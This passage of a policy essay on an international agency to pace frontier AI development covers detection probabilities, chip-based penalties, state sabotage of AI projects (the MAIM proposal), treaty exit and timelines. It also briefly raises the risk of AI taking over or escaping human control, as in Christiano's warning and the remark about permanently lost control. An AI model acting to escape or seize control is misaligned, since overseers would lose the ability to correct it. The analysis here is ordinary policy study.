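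Governments have found one way to prevent a veto from blocking sanctions. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the UN Security Council agreed that its sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could ensure that the sanctions returned by vetoing that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

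An AI agreement could use the same method to impose penalties automatically. But the United States and China would have to give up their protection before knowing which of them would be accused. They would more readily accept automatic penalties that applied only to others.

### How likely does detection have to be?

The game in the first section can show how good inspections need to be. In that game, pacing together earned each side 3, while cheating earned 4 if unnoticed and 2 if caught early. If p is the probability of early detection, cheating earns 4(1 − p) + 2p = 4 − 2p on average. That is less than 3 only if p is more than one half, so inspectors would have to catch more than half of all cheats early to make cheating the worse choice.

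Now suppose a state caught cheating also suffers a penalty S, such as lost trade. Cheating then earns 4 − (2 + S)p, so a state does better by keeping the rules if p > 1/(2 + S). The required probability falls to one quarter with a penalty of 2 and to one tenth with a penalty of 8. Governments can therefore make up for weak inspections with heavy penalties, up to a point.

The penalty also has to be believable. If other governments have only a one-in-four chance of imposing the penalty of 8, it deters no better than a certain penalty of 2. If a veto is certain to block the penalty, the required probability returns to one half.

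Detection has to be far more reliable if a cheat could gain a decisive lead that nobody could reverse. Suppose successful cheating earns W instead of 4, and the penalty is 2. The probability of detection then has to exceed 1 − 3/W to deter cheating. Inspectors have to catch more than 97 per cent of cheats if W is 100, and more than 99.7 per cent if W is 1,000. No method in the previous section comes close to those rates against a government determined to hide its cheating.

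A state with an overwhelming lead in AI could ignore even heavier penalties. Detection helps only if it comes while other states can still respond. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could get such a lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully automated research could turn a gap of a few months into an overwhelming one.

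Scher and colleagues think cheating only appears to offer an advantage, because whoever won the race to superintelligence would lose control of it. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat even if nobody was watching. Convincing leaders of the danger could therefore improve compliance more than better inspections would, but inspections are most needed when some leaders remain unconvinced.

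### Which penalties would hurt?

| Penalty | How soon it would hurt | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more chips | Months | Countries that import their chips | Chips already delivered keep working |
| No more chip-making equipment | Years | Countries building their own chip industry | Too slow to stop a current project |
| Loss of shared benefits | Days, if the benefits are online services | Countries without frontier developers | Countries keep what they already have |
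| Exclusion from markets | Weeks or months | Smaller exporters | Buyers suffer too |
| Others resume development | Weeks or months | The United States and China | It restarts the race |
| Sabotage | Hours or weeks | Large projects in known places | It could start a war |

Resuming development is the easiest threat to believe, because the other side would want to do it anyway. It is already why a detected cheat earns only 2 in the game. But it punishes every country, including those that kept their promises.

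*Chips for Peace*, a proposal by former OpenAI employee Cullen O'Keefe, would enforce its rules mainly by controlling access to chips. Members would regulate their frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, and keep non-members from getting dangerous systems. They would check one another's compliance through expert inspections, peer reviews and intelligence. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of frontier chips and software.

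The threat is serious because, by O'Keefe's count, the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. He thought these countries could begin with something like COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. They might later extend the controls to cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models.

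O'Keefe acknowledges that chips have many more harmless uses than enriched uranium, so cutting off a country's supply would also hurt its hospitals and businesses. He also warns that China's attempt to build an independent chip industry could seriously weaken the scheme unless China joined.

A more immediate problem with using chips to influence China is that the United States already withholds its best ones, and in November it restricted remote access to them as well. A threat to cut off supplies works only if China can keep receiving chips by obeying the rules, so the United States has less left to threaten. It could still relax these controls as part of a deal and tighten them again after a breach.

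Nobody has similar power over the United States. The Netherlands and Taiwan control essential steps in making advanced chips, but both depend on American protection. China can restrict exports of materials such as gallium, though that would hurt many other countries too.

Export controls also have drawbacks for the country that imposes them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that overly strict controls would cut American companies off from major foreign markets, while lifting most controls on countries other than China would allow large-scale smuggling to continue. It preferred to sort countries into tiers and use chips to make deals with those not firmly aligned with either the United States or China. That would give Washington influence over many countries, but a country that got chips for siding with America against China would not necessarily have promised to limit its own AI development.

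### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than let it become dominant. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that no nuclear power will attack another because both would be destroyed.

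Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a model and, in extreme cases, extend to destroying data centres or chip factories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that sabotage may happen by default, and that the threat alone might deter countries from provocative AI projects. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a gloomier result in a simple game between the United States and China. Cooperation produced the most economic growth, but each side did best for itself by choosing sabotage.

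Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state would strike before its rival finished a dangerous project. Hendrycks and Khoja say the clearest reason to strike would be fully autonomous AI research. They want governments to discuss such red lines, agree on steps between a warning and an attack, and let each other verify what they are doing.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country that obeyed the threat would lose about as much as one that ignored it and was attacked, because either would lose its AI programme. If sabotage in the game only returns a cheater to the 3 it would have earned by pacing, trying to cheat earns an expected 4(1 − p) + 3p, or 4 − p, which is more than 3 unless detection is certain (p = 1).

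Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state racing under threat of sabotage would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. That expense, like the loss of an expensive data centre, would make cheating less worthwhile. Their answer is reasonable, but it means that sabotage deters only if it does more than delay the target, and the most damaging attacks are also the most likely to start a war.

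Sabotage may also fail to stop a programme. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and had far more enriched uranium fifteen years later.

Critics also doubt that governments would know when to strike. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal's supporters admit. David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft treaty, thinks automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have this taking months or years, and that governments could agree on earlier red lines if it would be faster.

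Since 2025, it has become harder to tell whether this red line has been crossed, as AI has taken over more of the research while people still direct it. There may be no particular day when research becomes fully autonomous, and two governments could disagree for months about whether it had.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, breaks the deterrence argument into three claims: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, it would resort to sabotage to prevent this, and the United States would back down to avoid a world war. The argument holds only if all three are true. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the argument would have about a 34 per cent chance of holding.

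Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They are right that states may consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and discussing red lines in advance could prevent some mistakes. But their case depends on data centres remaining easy to attack. Developers need better security to keep criminals from stealing their models, and the same improvements would make sabotage harder. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. OpenAI and Anthropic would find that advice difficult to follow after this year's security failures.

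In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and measures that help countries withstand shocks. These carry less risk of war, but restraint still requires some way to respond to a country that breaks its promise.

Scher and colleagues allow sabotage in their proposed treaty but restrict its use. A government would normally have to try sanctions and appeal to the Security Council first. It would have to publish its reasons, limit civilian harm, and stop once the threat was over, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues base this provision on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the bombing.

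### Why would countries without frontier developers join?

A country such as Kenya has little frontier AI to give up, but if it joined, it would still have to register large groups of chips, admit inspectors and refuse data centres to companies trying to escape the rules. O'Keefe proposes compensating such countries with cheap access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training or cash. He wants the recipient countries to decide what to ask for, since their needs differ and some feel that the IAEA's similar programmes have fallen short.

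The benefits would also help enforce the rules, because losing them would add to the penalty S. A small country would probably gain little from a secret training run, so even modest benefits could persuade it to comply.

O'Keefe warns that a country must not be able to leave the agreement and keep chips or model weights that would let it build dangerous systems. Online access is safest because the provider can withdraw it in minutes. But for the same reason, a government might not want its hospitals or tax offices to depend on it. A compromise would be to give countries chips for ordinary uses but keep them in data centres that inspectors monitor.

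Some countries want their own large data centres mainly because they fear missing out on AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) suggested that the United States reduce this demand by supporting useful AI applications abroad, which it presented as a way to make America the preferred partner. This could also help an AI agency by leaving it fewer large data centres to inspect. It would work better if China offered its models on the same terms, so that joining the agency did not mean choosing a side.

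### What about countries that stay out or leave?

A treaty does not bind a country that refuses to sign it, though a Security Council decision would. Treaty members could still refuse to sell that country AI chips. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with non-members in the harmful chemicals and some products containing them. This gave those countries a reason to join, and eventually every UN member did. Trade restrictions would work best on countries that needed to import AI chips. They would also discourage companies from moving to a country outside the agreement, because a data centre there could not easily expand.

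MIRI's draft would also let members spy on non-members and take protective actions against them. A non-member would not have accepted the treaty's limits on its AI or promised not to retaliate, so attacking it would be riskier, both legally and militarily, than attacking a member.

Leaving is a harder problem, because a member could use its time in the agreement to prepare. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. MIRI's draft requires 12 months, during which the departing country would have to hand over its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If the country kept them and stopped admitting inspectors, it could use 100,000 chips to complete three runs like the Canadian company's before the 12 months ended.

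Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches for permanently disabling the chips in each other's data centres. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Governments could also put the most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

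Washington and Beijing would probably resist all of these safeguards, as they would chips that need foreign permission to run, because a rival could use them as a weapon in an unrelated dispute. Without such safeguards, if either country left the agreement, the other could resume development, restrict trade or risk attacking a nuclear power, but it could not force its rival to return.

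## Would an agency make the world safer, and could it be built in time?

An international AI agency would make the world safer if it gave rival governments enough confidence in each other to slow down before AI became uncontrollable. Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, compare the problem to a stag hunt in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). Hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat for days. If one runs off after a hare, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Nobody prefers the hare, so each hunter will stay if the others seem likely to.

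The stag hunt has the same structure as the game in the first section where cheating is detected early. Landemore and Tang conclude that governments need assurance, which requires verification and a witness that every side believes. They doubt that evaluators hired by the companies, using thresholds the companies set, could reassure a rival government.

An agency could check whether countries were keeping to agreed limits on AI development. Washington and Beijing could also inspect each other without one, as Washington and Moscow did under nuclear arms treaties. However, an agency's permanent staff could keep counting chips when relations soured and adjust the thresholds as training methods improved. It could also give about 190 other countries evidence that they would otherwise get only from the two rivals. The case for an agency depends on three beliefs: that advanced AI might do irreversible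 harm, that extra time would reduce the danger, and that countries would race without an agreement. Someone who rejects any of these has little reason to want an agency with power over the pace of development.

### Would it concentrate power or protect authoritarian governments?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Even some supporters of pacing worry about such control. According to thezvi, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter promised to resist "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates".

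How dangerous an agency would be depends on its design. An inspectorate that counts chips and publishes its findings would have no police and no models of its own, but MAGIC's single laboratory would have the most powerful AI in the world. MIRI's research ban would require governments to monitor scientists, and an authoritarian government could use it as an excuse to jail people it disliked. Neither plan would affect the surveillance systems that such governments already run.

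Supporters of an agency can reply that the race also concentrates power in a few companies and two governments. Members could forbid the agency to build AI and make its powers expire unless they voted to renew them. Racing also may not keep powerful AI from authoritarian governments. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it "entirely possible" that China's government is stealing model weights from American companies. If so, faster American progress also speeds up China's. These replies adequately answer the objections to an inspectorate, but not the objections to a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI.

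### Would it cost lives and economic growth?

In January, before he called for a slowdown, Amodei warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that government intervention can "potentially destroy economic value" and that regulations often backfire. AI could also save lives. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva in July that responsibly governed AI could help with health care, education and farming, according to Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026).

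A rough calculation illustrates the disagreement over slowing AI down. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Delaying it by one year would then mean 6 million deaths that it could have prevented. But if AI might otherwise kill all 8.2 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives on average than it loses if it lowers the probability of that disaster by more than about 0.07 percentage points. That is less than a hundredth of the risk for someone who puts it at 10 per cent, but more than the entire risk for someone who puts it at 0.01 per cent, who should therefore oppose the delay. The figure of a tenth is invented, and the delay helps only if people use the time to make AI safer.

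Governments could reduce the downsides of pacing AI development by leaving existing models in use. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress suggest that companies that cross a danger threshold should move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading today's AI faster. They are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

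### Would it protect today's leading companies?

Fist and colleagues also warn against creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. Fixed costs could have this effect. If a safety case costs $20 million, it adds 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 40 per cent to the cost of a $50 million run. A threshold that exempts smaller runs would mostly solve this problem, and an agency could test newcomers' models for free.

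A strict cap would leave today's leading AI companies with the best products for as long as it lasted. Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep selling models they had trained before the agreement, but nobody could train a new one to match them. Governments would probably have to control prices or make the leaders license their models to competitors.

### Would it give up the American lead?

Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Trump and Bessent have also prioritized staying ahead. Fist and colleagues want to extend the lead too, partly to have more time to manage the risks and partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

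An equal limit would preserve the American lead if both sides kept to it, so the objection is mainly about cheating. The head of the Frontier Model Forum put the lead at four to six months. If American developers stopped and Chinese ones secretly continued at full speed, the Chinese would catch up in that time. Koopmanschap and Barten could not completely rule out a government hiding 100,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the 1.1 million that Epoch AI attributes to China. A secret programme with a tenth of China's computing power might need 40 to 60 months to catch up, if progress slowed in proportion. Inspectors would therefore probably have years to find it, unless its researchers discovered much more efficient methods.

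Landemore and Tang point out that fear of China is also the main argument against binding rules at home. Ending the international race would remove that argument.

### Would it create false confidence?

An agency could do harm if governments trusted its reports too much. A president who took a clean report as proof of compliance might stop looking for violations. Suppose American officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that China is cheating, and inspectors would have a 50 per cent chance of catching it if it were. If the inspectors find nothing, the officials should lower their estimate to about 11 per cent. If the inspectors had only a 10 per cent chance of catching it, the estimate should fall only to about 18 per cent.

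The agency could publish estimates of what it would miss and pay independent teams to try to hide chips from its inspectors. The officials would still have some doubt, but they would have more evidence than without inspections. This objection is a strong reason not to advertise an agency as a guarantee, but it counts less against building one.

### How do the alternatives compare?

| Option | How soon could it start? | Whom would it cover? | How easily could governments undo it? |
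|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | Probably years | Its members | With difficulty, if a treaty creates it |
| American law | Months, if it survives a veto | Developers under American law | Congress could repeal it |
| Agreement among democracies | Months or years | Most leading developers and chipmakers, but not China's | Members could leave |
| Narrow US–China deal | Weeks or years, depending on two leaders | Nearly all frontier developers | Either side could leave |
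| Better defences only | Now | Whoever receives them | Easily, for the most part |
| Global citizens' assembly | Months for a first draft | Everyone, in principle | It would bind nobody |

National law is the quickest way to bind frontier developers. According to Wiblin, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures have a better chance, such as requiring companies to protect their model weights. He also sees signs of support for whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports. An international agency would need laws like these anyway, but US laws would not restrain China.

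Another approach is to improve existing institutions. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) called this the most desirable and realistic path, because competition between states makes deeper cooperation difficult. Improving them would help governments prepare for a slowdown, but no existing global body can limit a training run.

Democracies could cooperate through Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure the supply of chips and other technology. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, notes that the partnership relies on shared economic interests instead of shared values. That might make it last longer. But Beijing would probably see limits agreed by this group, alongside export controls, as a plan to extend the members' lead.

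Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, would start with the United States and China, which "seem like all you'd need to begin with", thezvi reports. The stag hunt also favours starting with few countries. Suppose each country has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others. A country with one partner can then be 90 per cent sure that its partner will keep its promise. With seven partners, it can be only 48 per cent sure that all of them will, which is below the level at which pacing was worthwhile in the first section. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to limit its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot let outsiders examine model weights and training. A deal that covered only the number and location of chips would avoid the second problem.

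Governments can strengthen their defences without anyone else's agreement. According to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported in November that four leading chatbots had helped its investigators plan a bombing and a power-grid attack that could have worked. Each plan took less than 12 hours. These models already exist, so better physical security would help against such attacks even if AI development stopped tomorrow. But stronger defences would be much less reliable against an AI system that was better than the defenders at finding weaknesses.

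### Could a citizens' assembly set the pace?

Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposes to ask the public. She and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August, described how a worldwide consultation might work:

1. Chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. This could produce a draft within months.
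2. People would discuss the questions with each other online, with AI systems moderating.
3. Local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could approve, change or replace the draft.

The result would not be legally binding. Landemore hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

Public participation has had some success on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans, and a model trained on them was less biased in some areas. Influencing governments is harder. In 2021 a global assembly of 100 people chosen by lot produced a declaration on the environment, but Internazionale concedes that it had no effect. Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu are among the backers of a permanent assembly that started in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press'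 *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race*.

Landemore admits that the first draft might not represent humanity, and that chatbots can be more secular or individualist than any society. The companies whose pace was in question would also collect the answers. Micah Weinberg of the Carnegie Endowment argues that democratic institutions "currently lack the capacity" to govern this kind of AI-assisted consultation. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* argues that Landemore's broader plan to replace elected politicians with ordinary citizens would be undemocratic.

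Chinese members of an assembly might also be unable to speak freely, and an assembly can't count chips. But it could help establish how much risk people will accept in return for AI's benefits, a question inspectors have no special authority to answer.

### How much time is there?

If negotiations began in January 2027 and moved as fast as those that created the Financial Action Task Force, an AI agency would start its first reviews in 2029 or 2030. Inspections would begin in 2034 at the pace of the US–Soviet missile treaty, and in 2041 at the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

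Political will explains much of this difference. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to a deal on missiles at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986, and inspections began 21 months later. But inspectors already knew how to recognise a missile, and the two leaders could build on years of earlier talks.

Forecasts of rapid AI progress leave less time than that. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, and able to work alone for weeks, could be one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said in July that many experts thought an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI research) was plausible within two years. According to Kornbluh, OpenAI board member Paul Christiano has warned of "a meaningful risk" that AI will take over in the next six to 12 months. None of these statements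 includes a probability, but METR found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which makes the statements harder to dismiss.

Other forecasts are much slower. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That survey predates the models that now write most of Anthropic's code. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in 2025 that AI would transform society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Their argument applies better to hospitals and banks than to AI companies, which can use a new model the day they finish training it.

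If the fast forecasts are right, no new agency will be ready in time. Governments would have to rely on their own powers to stop a training run, on the incident channel, and perhaps on an emergency deal between Trump and Xi to switch off large groups of chips. An agency could later help maintain a pause that governments had already started.

If the slow forecasts are right, governments have time to test inspections and learn from mistakes, and strict limits now would delay useful AI for little gain. An early start would matter most if dangerous automated research arrived in the early 2030s, because a treaty that took seven years might be ready just in time if talks began now, but not if they began in 2030.

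### Will governments act only after a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global rules "may only become possible when the costs of inaction become too great". They studied three crises:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08** led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks.
- **The WannaCry attack of 2017** infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million and led to reforms in Britain, but it produced little new international governance.
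- **The COVID-19 pandemic** killed at least 7 million people, but governments built little lasting international machinery in response.

They conclude that a crisis is most likely to prompt international action when it hurts all the major powers, its cause is clear, suitable institutions already exist, and someone has the authority to act quickly. The July attack on Hugging Face met few of these conditions. Investigators soon found the cause, but the attack mainly harmed one American company, and no international body had authority over the company responsible. Governments did little more than hold a debate and promise to warn each other.

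Three cases are too few to show how often crises lead to good rules, and some agreements have come from foresight. In 1967 the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there. That was easier than limiting AI because nobody had to give up a weapon or a profitable business. Nuclear safety may be a better guide. Governments adopted conventions on early warning and emergency help within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, but took until 1994 to adopt one on the safety of nuclear power stations. The United States and China have already promised to warn each other about AI incidents, so a crisis might quickly lead to more such promises while limits on training still took years.

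Rules made in a crisis can also be bad. The emergency powers that let leaders get around a veto let them ignore sensible objections too. After the financial crisis, poorer countries had to live with rules they had little part in writing. An AI disaster could lead Washington and Beijing to blame each other, as they did during the pandemic. If people had permanently lost control of an AI system, they might get no chance to write rules afterwards.

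Wilkinson and colleagues share many of these worries and do not want anyone to wait for a disaster. They recommend draft treaties with a fixed core and optional parts, so that governments could choose what fitted the emergency. Ozone negotiators had a draft amendment ready years before governments agreed in 2016 to cut back a group of powerful greenhouse gases. Wilkinson and colleagues also want AI safety institutes to have a formal role in emergencies, and companies to have tested ways of shutting models down. The leaders' working group could start drafting such a treaty now without deciding whether a slowdown is necessary.

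### What do the public and experts want?

Americans say they prefer safety to speed. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In late 2026 Wiblin reported that 67 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly, though he did not give the sample size.

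In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and few people would object to the words "safe and controllable".

Support for international rules is broad but less specific. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and about three-quarters wanted international laws on AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median shares who did were 53 per cent for the European Union, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. An agency run by the United States and China would therefore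 start with little public trust.

Experts also want more regulation, though the evidence is thinner. In 2024 Pew asked 1,013 AI experts in the United States whether they worried more that their government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-six per cent said not far enough, as did 58 per cent of 5,410 members of the public.

None of these questions was about an agency that could inspect companies or stop a training run. Support might be much lower if a question mentioned Chinese inspectors in American data centres, and higher if it mentioned American inspectors in Chinese ones.
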